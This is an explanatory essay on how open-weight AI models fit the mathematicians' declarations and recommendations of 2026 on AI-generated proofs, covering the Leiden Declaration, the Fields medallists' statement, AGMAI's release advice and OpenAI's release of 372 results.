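# Open-weight AI models and the governance of AI-driven mathematics

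## Open weights and the arrival of AI-made proofs

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the model's learned numbers, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. In 2026 AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics, and mathematicians responded with declarations and recommendations about how AI laboratories should behave. Those texts presuppose that a few identifiable organisations control who uses their models, but nobody has that control over a model that thousands of strangers have already downloaded.

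### Weights, and who holds them

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, then adjusting them further so that it follows instructions and works through problems. The result is a very large file. Anyone who has the file can run the model without asking its developer, or train it further to change its behavior.

Developers differ in how much they release. In *Open Language Models*, an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguished open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. The OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 are open-source. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall between the two categories because NVIDIA releases much of the data but not all of it. People often use "open source" loosely for any model that can be downloaded. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI*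 (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. A public consortium in Switzerland did publish weights, data and training code together. The difference matters for mathematics because only someone with the training data can check whether it already contained the idea behind a model's apparently new proof.

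Claude, from Anthropic, and the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are closed models. Outsiders can use them through the developer's service, or through a host the developer has authorised, but never hold the weights. Some closed models are internal, meaning that the developer uses them but has not released them to the public. Several of the proofs described below came from internal models.

### What release changes for the developer

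| After training, can the developer... | Internal model | Closed model on public offer | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| watch how people use it? | Yes | Yes, where requests pass through its servers | Only on its own hosted service |
| refuse a request? | Yes | Yes, and it can close the account | Only through refusals trained into the weights, which a holder can train out |
| withdraw it? | Yes | Yes | No; it can stop offering the file, but existing copies keep working |
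| update it? | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Only for people who choose to download the new version |

A developer that publishes weights still has one means of control, the licence. The permissive licences that DeepSeek and Alibaba use let people do almost anything as long as they keep the copyright notice. Other developers add conditions, which Lambert sorts into revenue thresholds, branding rules and restrictions on use. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 and earn more than $20 million. Google reserved a right to restrict use remotely in its terms for the first three generations of Gemma models, but dropped those terms for the fourth. Courts have hardly tested any of these licences. The revenue and branding conditions also mainly affect large businesses, which are easy to find anyway. A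 mathematician running Kimi K3 on a university server would not trigger the revenue conditions.

Many people who use open-weight models rent access from a hosting company, which can log and refuse requests much as OpenAI can. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, by Mozilla's count. Someone can therefore often monitor use, though not necessarily the developer, and a user who dislikes one host's rules can move to another or buy hardware. A university department can afford the hardware, and the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of a widely used capability index.

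### How a model produces a proof

A language model usually fails in a single attempt at a hard research problem. It becomes capable of research through a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, repeated attempts and checks. Anthropic described one such effort, in which a staff member who is not a mathematician told an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, the famous conjecture about prime numbers. The model generated and tried 650 ideas without success. He told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which are further instances of the model with their own tasks. They wrote hundreds of short programs and ran thousands of numerical checks against known values. The second attempt did not settle the hypothesis, but it produced a new lower bound in the theory around it, using 31 million tokens (words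 or pieces of words) of output.

A harness is ordinary software, and anyone who has downloaded weights can build one, but computing power is harder to get. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, the largest effort of the year, would have been expensive even with free weights. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once, and they produced approximately 130 billion tokens on that problem, about four thousand times as many as in Anthropic's example.

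All this produces an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, which may hide a gap that takes experts months to find. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, is designed to rule out such gaps. Someone rewrites the statement and its proof in Lean's language, a process called formalization, and the computer then verifies that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Mathematicians adopted Lean gradually. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), a turning point came in 2021, when Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked the community to validate his complicated new proof in Lean.

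AI has also sped up formalization, which is slow by hand. The original 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 129 pages, and a group around Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had been working on a Lean version since 2024. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, finished one in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean checks every proof the same way, so a correct proof from an anonymous user of an open-weight model passes just as one from OpenAI does. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant, which a later section discusses.

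### The results of 2026

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that the maximum grows only barely faster than n, reaching at most n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, but they could not have tried the model themselves because, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) noted, it was not available to the public.

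The July result came closest to being made with a tool in general use. Terence Tao set out the problem on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The problem concerns polynomial maps from n complex variables to n complex variables whose Jacobian determinant (a measure of how the map stretches space near each point) is the same non-zero number everywhere. Such a map is reversible near every point, and the conjecture was that it must also be reversible as a whole, by another polynomial map. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample in three dimensions on 20 July. His announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Others verified the counterexample by computer within a day. Among them, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used Isabelle, a proof checker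 unrelated to Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* identifies the model as Claude Fable 5, which by August was a commercial product with a list price.

OpenAI followed on 1 August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal version of Astra, its next major model, found the arguments for these results and formalized them in Lean, and people prepared the manuscripts with its help. The problems had seen no progress on their main questions for at least a decade. They ranged from how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions to a conjecture of Alain Connes about groups, which Astra disproved. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its public prices, which many individuals could afford.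 But Astra was still awaiting release two days later, according to Quartz (2026). It became public about a month after the announcement, as GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

By then OpenAI had a stronger model. On 8 September it published a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars since 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can, with an example of a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, reaches unbounded speed in a finite time. OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August, and the agents finished the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. Astra took another 17 hours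 to produce the Lean version. Outsiders had no access to the model and almost no time to learn that it existed.

The announcement also raised a concern about how the companies behind closed models use customers' data. OpenAI had started the effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem on fluids without viscosity. Both had used OpenAI's products. The company said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models. Mathematicians who run downloaded weights on their own computers do not have to rely on such an assurance.

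On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Only some came with Lean certificates. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for much of her career and found the paper proving it impossible to read without AI help. She used Astra, which was publicly available by then, to gather the paper's scattered claims into something she could assess.

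Alpöge followed on 20 November with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. The hypothesis says that the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on a single line, which tightly limits how irregularly the primes can be distributed. The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis. It runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson (2026) reported that day in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis a day later, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Early accounts credit "Claude" or "Anthropic models" without a version number, so it is unclear whether a paying customer could have used the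 same model.

Three days after that, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The problem concerns the permanent of an n × n matrix, a sum with the same terms as the determinant but with every sign positive. Determinants are easy to compute, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no scheme of additions and multiplications can compute permanents in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least like exp(c (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, which eventually exceeds any fixed power n^k, or exp(k log n). OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. An internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof and wrote the paper, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of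 VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, so here too outsiders could read the result but not use the model.

All of these results came from OpenAI or from people at Anthropic, so critics knew whom to address. After the August announcement, the programmer Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, objected that OpenAI had not published its prompts or said how many problems it had tried without success. OpenAI used the same announcement to address the signers of the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics. Norms depend on this kind of exchange, in which one party makes a request and another complies or visibly declines. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who is running it, and the user may be a student, a company in another country or an anonymous account. It is unclear how norms could influence users who cannot be identified.

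## What the mathematicians' declarations ask, and of whom

Mathematicians set out their position on AI in four main texts between June and October 2026. The Leiden Declaration makes recommendations, mostly to mathematicians and their institutions. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement criticising AI companies. An advisory group told AI laboratories how to release their results, and the Association for Human Mathematics asked its members to sign a pledge. None of the four addresses a fixed list of companies, and none can be enforced against a company or a stranger who ignores it. A person running an open-weight model at home could do most of what the texts ask of authors. The requests to laboratories fit that person badly because they assume an organisation that announces results, has money to spend and decides who can use its model.

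### Recommendations to mathematicians and their institutions

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. About 60 people from 10 countries attended, including mathematicians, philosophers, historians and social scientists. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology convened a smaller working group, which spent eight months on the text and took comments from other mathematicians before publishing it on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medals, endorses the declaration. Individuals can also sign it, and its *Signatories* page has listed 4,487 names.

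The drafters begin with the values they want to preserve, such as clear attribution, independent checking and mathematicians' freedom to choose their own problems. They accept that a proof may be very long or difficult, but say that "no proprietary knowledge or equipment should be required" to understand it. *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, an announcement on the website of Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, raises the case of a proof from a proprietary model that academic researchers cannot use. Open weights partly address that worry, because a sceptical reader can download the model and try it. They do nothing about other threats the drafters list, such as plausible arguments with hidden errors or models that repeat published ideas without citing them.

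Eleven recommendations address individual mathematicians. Authors should add a section to each paper disclosing the software and computing they used, including language models and proof assistants such as Lean. They should look for the earlier work that made a result possible, and say so in the paper if they cannot trace it. They alone are responsible for the correctness of the argument and the citations, and they should not give credit to an AI system. None of this depends on who made the model or where it runs, so a mathematician using a downloaded copy of Qwen can write the same disclosure as a ChatGPT subscriber.

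One recommendation mildly favours open-weight models. The drafters ask mathematicians to consider whether "non-proprietary, energy-efficient, or small-scale systems" would be enough for the task and, if not, whether protecting the declaration's values is worth a delay. They do not define "non-proprietary". OLMo surely qualifies, because its data and code are public. Kimi K3 is harder to classify, because anyone can download it but its licence sets conditions for large businesses. It is also too large to count as a small-scale system.

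Another eight recommendations are for mathematical organisations and not-for-profit funders. Professional societies should lead on rules for disclosure, authorship and reviewing. They should hold automated results to standards that match the risks, for instance by requiring a human description of the central argument. They should also insist on peer-reviewed publication, even when a press release or blog post comes first. Funders should consider the declaration's values when academics seek money to work with industrial partners. Governments should regulate the AI industry, strengthen authors' rights and pay for public computing. Universities receive little direct attention, though the drafters want independent research laboratories that universities might host.

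The drafters ask least of companies. They concede that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions, so they address collaborations between mathematicians and industry. They ask that these collaborations meet the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues and leave employees free to speak openly about company policy. Almost none of this would apply to a company that publishes weights but does not work with mathematicians.

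A person who ignores the declaration faces no consequence unless a journal rejects their paper or a funder refuses their grant. Rodrigo Ochigame, a member of the working group, said in Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics* that disclosure of tools might be the easiest recommendation to implement. An author can also easily evade it by rewriting a model's argument in their own words and leaving out the disclosure.

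Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, also criticizes the declaration over credit, pointing out that mathematicians cite the results they use but not normally all the work behind them. If AI systems produce a growing share of new proofs, later papers will mostly cite AI-made results and no longer cite the human work those results relied on. Bachman thinks this dilution may be unavoidable and that none of the recommendations deals with it. The request to search for sources and admit gaps partly addresses the problem, since it covers the first step in the chain of citations. At later steps, the problem is the same whether the proofs come from OpenAI or from thousands of people with downloaded models, although in the second case there would be nobody to ask for more complete citations.

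### A complaint about the companies

The Fields medallists published their statement on 11 September, soon after OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Tao (2026) wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the statement came out of a week of discussions among them, and regretted that they had no time for the kind of consultation that preceded the Leiden Declaration. His fellow signatories include Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Pierre Deligne. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had added their names by 22 September, according to *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* by Martin Hairer (2026), one of the original 25 signatories.

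The medallists argue that the solution to a famous problem has usually been a sign that someone had a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until it could go into a textbook. Solving the problem was therefore a proxy for understanding. AI companies use problems as a benchmark, and the medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers will use up good problems without producing that understanding. They also object that companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly or credited earlier work. They add that an AI system's ideas would never become part of mathematics without mathematicians willing to develop them.

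The statement makes no specific demand. It ends by calling on mathematicians, AI companies and society to address the problem urgently, and predicts that the outcome will depend largely on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology". For an internal model at OpenAI, those humans are identifiable people at the company, but once a developer has published a model's weights, they include everyone who has a copy.

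Some critics shared the medallists' alarm. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but declined to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) explains that mathematicians differ in whether they solve problems to gain understanding or seek understanding to solve problems. He counts himself among the many who care a good deal about problem-solving, and did not want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He also worried about a bitter split among mathematicians. He disclosed that OpenAI had given him early, free access to models but had never paid him.

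The Proofs and Prompts blog post *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two more objections. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, found it naive to complain that corporations have commercial aims. He thought the medallists should have criticised their own institutions, which have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that standards of understanding have changed before. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, and rely on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb fully. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI-made proofs in the same way, and to learn from this what is worth understanding.

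The medallists had already granted part of Nguyen's point when they wrote that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine mathematical study. His argument works better for a few celebrated theorems than for hundreds of results at once, because there are few mathematicians to interpret them. Doğan's criticism matters more for open-weight models. A department that counts papers gives every applicant a reason to produce them with whatever model is available, and it could change that policy without any AI company's cooperation.

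The statement made no demands, but OpenAI responded to it quickly. According to Hairer, that response first prompted the creation of the advisory group that produced the most detailed recommendations so far.

### Advice on releasing results

OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. Its nine members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Gowers, Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical support. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing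 open problems. AGMAI's first task was to advise the company on how to release the results.

Many mathematicians were suspicious, and Hairer replied to them the next day. He wrote that members take no money from AI companies and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality. He conceded that nine people could not represent the whole community, that companies could ignore their advice, and that companies would probably use it for publicity. But he had complained about how laboratories published their results, and he thought it would be hypocritical to refuse when one of them asked how to do better. A reader, Jerome Buzzi, commented that the companies could easily have hired academics to teach them scholarly standards if they had cared about them, and that mathematicians would do better to organise themselves. Buzzi has the stronger case when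 results are made with open-weight models, because there may be no company to advise.

AGMAI asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean and received more than 600 replies. The survey concerned one situation, in which OpenAI had announced, without giving details, that many results existed. The group reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents (the largest share, but not necessarily a majority) supported its recommendations. Because respondents chose to take part and the survey was about OpenAI, their answers may not reflect what mathematicians would want from the users of a downloaded model.

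*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which AGMAI published on 29 September, first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. The rest is advice for laboratories that continue anyway, and the advice depends on whether anyone understands the proof.

If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants the usual procedure. The mathematician posts a preprint, submits the paper to a journal and gives talks about it. If the people who prompted the model do not understand its proof, the laboratory should do considerably more before and at release:

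- It should search the literature and cite papers that contain related ideas, even if the model found those ideas independently.
- It should have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper, with a readable introduction and precise statements.
- It should deposit the result in a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls, where the paper has a permanent identifier and a record of changes.
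- It should publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
- It should formalize the proof as far as possible, and state clearly what it has not formalized.
- It should explain how the problem was chosen. When it releases many results at once, it should also report how many comparable problems the models failed to solve.

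AGMAI asks that, after release, the laboratory pay for work that helps people understand the proof. The laboratory should not direct that work or choose who gets the money, which should go through existing non-profit institutions. The amount should depend on how important and complex the results are.

According to Capucci's (2026) summary of the recommendations on the social network Mastodon, the group also thinks laboratories would help mathematics more if they gave all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models, the most capable ones. He welcomed this and the request not to attack the problems.

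AGMAI has no decision-making power at any company. Its influence depends on whether a laboratory wants to keep mathematicians' goodwill and whether mathematicians can see if the laboratory followed AGMAI's advice.

### A pledge for individual mathematicians

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) takes a harder line, aiming to protect mathematics and its practitioners "from the jaws of AI companies". Its communications group announced the association on 12 September, and mathematicians at all career stages run it collectively. Working groups are preparing policies on teaching, hiring and journals. Membership is free and open to researchers from graduate level upwards.

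Members of the Association for Human Mathematics sign publicly and make two commitments, set out on its *Members* page. They will not provide commercial AI companies with technical labour, mathematical knowledge, consultation or publicity, and they will not publish AI-generated mathematical texts, including papers, referee reports and lecture notes. Those who join an optional "AI-free caucus" also promise not to use AI models in their research. The Association had 808 members in early October, 532 of them in the caucus. By 21 October it had 1,008, with 654 in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026).

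The promises about writing and research apply to every AI model, including one on a member's own laptop. The promise about companies is narrower. A member could help a university build an open model without breaking that promise, and could probably download Qwen, since downloading it gives Alibaba no labour or advice. Read strictly, the same promise would keep a member from joining AGMAI, even unpaid, because AGMAI exists to advise AI companies. Hairer had argued that refusing on principle to talk to the laboratories was an "ostrich" approach.

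Open weights would not address the main objection of the Association for Human Mathematics. On its home page, the Association argues that mathematical progress requires expertise that people acquire through writing and careful thinking, and that automated production undermines it. A free model automates the work as much as an expensive one. In its founding announcement, the Association also urges anyone who expects corporate AI to level the playing field to look around and reconsider.

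The pledge is a public promise that binds only members, and a member who secretly broke it would be hard to catch. The Association for Human Mathematics can still criticise outsiders. On 7 October, its *Statements* (2026) condemned OpenAI's release of the previous day and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Such an appeal can hurt a laboratory that wants mathematicians as advisers and employees, but it would have little effect on an individual who works alone.

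### The requests by addressee

The table sorts the main requests by who would have to act. The last three columns concern someone who runs an open-weight model at home and obtains a new proof with it. The medallists' statement is absent because it makes no specific request.

| Addressee | Request | Could the home user comply? | Does it apply to them? | Would anyone notice if they did not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
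| Author | Disclose the AI tools used (Leiden Declaration) | Yes | Yes, if they publish | Rarely |
| Author | Answer for correctness and citations (Leiden Declaration) | Yes, but with difficulty if they cannot follow the proof | Yes, if they publish | Yes, if readers find an error or a missing source |
| Author | Consider non-proprietary or small-scale tools (Leiden Declaration) | Yes, and they may have done so already | Yes | No |
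| Author | Publish no AI-generated text (Association for Human Mathematics) | Yes, by writing the paper themselves | Only if they are a member | Rarely |
| Publisher or professional society | Set rules for disclosure, authorship and reviewing (Leiden Declaration) | They can follow such rules | Only when they submit a paper | Perhaps, if an editor asks questions |
| Publisher or professional society | Insist on peer-reviewed publication (Leiden Declaration) | Yes, by submitting the paper | Indirectly | Yes, if the result appears only on a blog |
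| University or funder | Weigh the declaration's values when funding work with industry (Leiden Declaration) | Nothing to comply with | No | No |
| Government | Regulate the AI industry, protect authors' rights and fund public computing (Leiden Declaration) | Nothing to comply with until there is a law | No | It would depend on the law |
| AI laboratory | Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models (AGMAI) | Yes, if a released open-weight model does not count as proprietary | No | No |
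| AI laboratory | Publish the model's name, prompts, reasoning, time and cost (AGMAI) | Yes | No | Only if readers already know that AI was involved |
| AI laboratory | Report failures on comparable problems (AGMAI) | Yes, for their own attempts | No | No |
| AI laboratory | Formalize the proof as far as possible (AGMAI) | Sometimes, with enough computing power | No | Yes, because there would be no Lean file |
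| AI laboratory | Pay for work on understanding the proof (AGMAI) | Rarely | No | No |

The entries for AI laboratories do not single out OpenAI or Anthropic. AGMAI is willing to advise every company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI could all qualify. If Moonshot used a Kimi model to prove a famous conjecture and announced it, the recommendations would apply to Moonshot as they do to OpenAI, because it would have staff to search the literature, money for seminars and control over when to publish.

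AGMAI's advice does not cover what Moonshot should do about a proof that a stranger finds with Kimi. Moonshot did not prompt the model, may never hear of the result and has nothing to release. Part of this gap also exists for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose customers can find proofs on their own. But OpenAI could require its customers to disclose their use of Astra, or close the accounts of people who flood journals with papers. Moonshot could write a disclosure rule into its next licence, but it could not withdraw the copies that people already have.

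Suppose a retired engineer downloads a model, gives it an open problem and gets back forty pages that he cannot follow. AGMAI's procedure for papers that a human understands does not fit him, and the longer procedure is for laboratories. The Leiden declaration fits his case better. It welcomes newcomers from other fields, asks them to respect mathematicians' values, and holds him responsible for the proof's correctness if he publishes it. He could voluntarily meet much of AGMAI's standard by publishing his prompts and the model's full reasoning, which he has on his own machine, along with the exact version of the weights. A reader could then try to repeat the run, which no outsider can do with an OpenAI internal model. But he would only do this if he knew that mathematicians want these things and cared about what they want.

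Counting failures would be harder. A laboratory that tries a thousand problems and solves fifty can publish both numbers, which helps readers judge how capable its model is and how it chose what to announce. If a thousand people each try one problem on their own computers, the fifty who succeed may write papers, but the others will probably tell nobody. Readers would not know the success rate even if all fifty complied fully.

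### What counts as a proprietary model

Of AGMAI's recommendations, only the first could distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, and its wording is imprecise. The group observes that some laboratories test advanced problems on "proprietary models that remain inaccessible to the broader scientific community", then asks them to stop testing such problems on "proprietary models". The request therefore covers a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI owns but anyone can pay to use, even though the earlier description arguably does not.

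The Association for Human Mathematics took the request to be about access. Its October statement paraphrased AGMAI as telling companies not to test advanced problems on "internal models". AGMAI probably did mean access, since it introduced the request by describing models that other scientists could not use.

On this reading, the request does not cover a released open-weight model, because any scientist can download it, whatever legal rights the developer keeps. The exemption begins only on the day of release. If a developer spent the month before release running the same model on famous problems, it was testing them on an internal model, and its plan to publish the weights later would not have helped other mathematicians in the meantime. A company that downloads open weights, trains them further on mathematics and keeps the result to itself also has a proprietary model, even though most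 of the work behind it is public.

AGMAI does not say in its request whether it meant to leave out open-weight models. Its comments on access suggest that it would not object to mathematicians using them. If laboratories would help mathematics most by giving everyone equitable access to their best models, publishing the weights provides much of what AGMAI wants, and it would be odd to discourage mathematicians from using them. The Leiden drafters prefer non-proprietary tools, which suggests that they would not object either.

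Besides its concern about access, AGMAI objects to proofs that nobody understands, missing citations and the burden on mathematicians who have to sort out the results. An open-weight model can cause all of these problems, and can cause more of them if more people use it. The exemption for released models fits the group's aims, but the lack of advice for the people who use them is probably an oversight. It seems to result from how the group started. OpenAI had a large collection of results from an internal model, AGMAI had about a week to advise on them, and the survey asked mathematicians about that case.

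Large differences in computing power would also remain if everyone had equal access to weights. If OpenAI had published the weights of its Navier–Stokes model beforehand, AGMAI's request would not have covered its work on the reading above, but hardly any university could have afforded the same attempt. Mathematicians need computing power as well as the model to have a fair chance at a problem, which is one reason the Leiden drafters ask governments to fund public infrastructure.

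## How one laboratory responded to the norms

On 6 October 2026, a week after AGMAI published its recommendations, OpenAI released AI-generated papers on 372 open problems. The company had asked mathematicians how to release the results. It followed most of AGMAI's advice at least in part, but rejected the first request, which was to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. The episode shows that mathematicians can get much of what they ask for from an AI developer when they know whom to ask and the developer wants their approval.

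### From a rumour to a request for advice

On 1 September, four days after it began training the model behind the release, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had resolved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes. It put the model to work on all six problems that were still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The effort grew from roughly 100 agents to 10,000 and used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

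The rumours came from the work of Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had spent almost a year on related problems, relying heavily on Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. According to a statement by Buckmaster, which Simon Willison summarised on his blog, OpenAI offered to wait for him to publish or to let him write the paper on OpenAI's own result. It would not accept Alpöge as a coauthor because he worked for a competitor. Buckmaster asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt, and eventually learned that it had done so after hearing about his work. He said he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI later addressed that question in public without fully settling it. It acknowledged the pair's priority on the equations for fluids without viscosity, and said it would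 not claim the prize.

When colleagues seem close to solving a problem, mathematicians have no firm rule against starting on it for that reason. They probably didn't need one because a late start was a serious handicap, but it is much less of a handicap with 10,000 agents.

OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof three days after the agents finished it, but withheld the details of its next results while AGMAI wrote its advice. The model had resolved more than 100 other problems at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians, and OpenAI said that this led to internal discussions about how to inform the field. On 21 September, ten days after the Fields medallists' complaint, it announced that the results existed.

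### The numbers

The release consisted of 722 papers in 372 groups, and OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Counting each group as one solved problem gives a success rate of 9.3%, but this includes partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those it attempted.

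A success rate also depends on how hard the problems are. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. A reader cannot tell what the difference means without knowing how the company chose the problems each time.

About 156 of the results (42%) came with complete Lean proofs. When Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. For some results, checking this is a small task. The most striking paper shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. Its Lean statement is nine lines long.

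Grossman (2026) notes in *Mathslopapocalypse* that OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 more within a day. These 17 papers are 2.4% of the 722. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research at this level. The low figure is only weak evidence that the other papers are sound, because hardly anyone could have read them closely in a day.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive individual subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that almost every result came from a single agent working from a single prompt. The paper on the zeta function was an exception.

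These costs exclude failed attempts. OpenAI attempted nearly 11 problems for each one on which it reported a result. If a failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, each result took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro including failures, or between $1,000 and $11,000.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have made this calculation for the ten results of August, because mathematicians had only rumours about the number of attempts. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that it was about 500, which would mean a success rate of 2%. In October OpenAI itself published the number of attempts, as AGMAI had asked.

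### The release against the recommendations

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Defended the practice | Not met |
| Name the model | Described it as the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof | Partly met |
| Publish the prompts | Published them for ten results | Partly met |
| Publish at least a summary of the model's reasoning | Published summaries for the same ten results | Partly met |
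| Publish the time taken and the estimated cost | Estimated the computing in hours of ChatGPT Pro | Partly met |
| Report failures | Published the number of problems attempted | Met |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of results and promised more | Partly met |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, with a public record of changes | Partly met |
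| Cite related work and write readable papers | Released papers of uneven quality and promised to improve | Partly met |
| Pay for work on understanding the proofs, through independent institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes | Partly met |

OpenAI answered the opening request only indirectly. It said that it was working to release the model, and that testing internal models on mathematics remained important because it speeds up the development of tools for scientists. The tests may have continued while AGMAI was giving its advice. One of the papers, which settles a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, is dated 5 October, six days after AGMAI asked laboratories to stop. That could be the date of the write-up, however, and the model may have found the proof earlier. AGMAI seems to have expected a refusal, because it wrote the rest of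 its advice for laboratories that would carry on.

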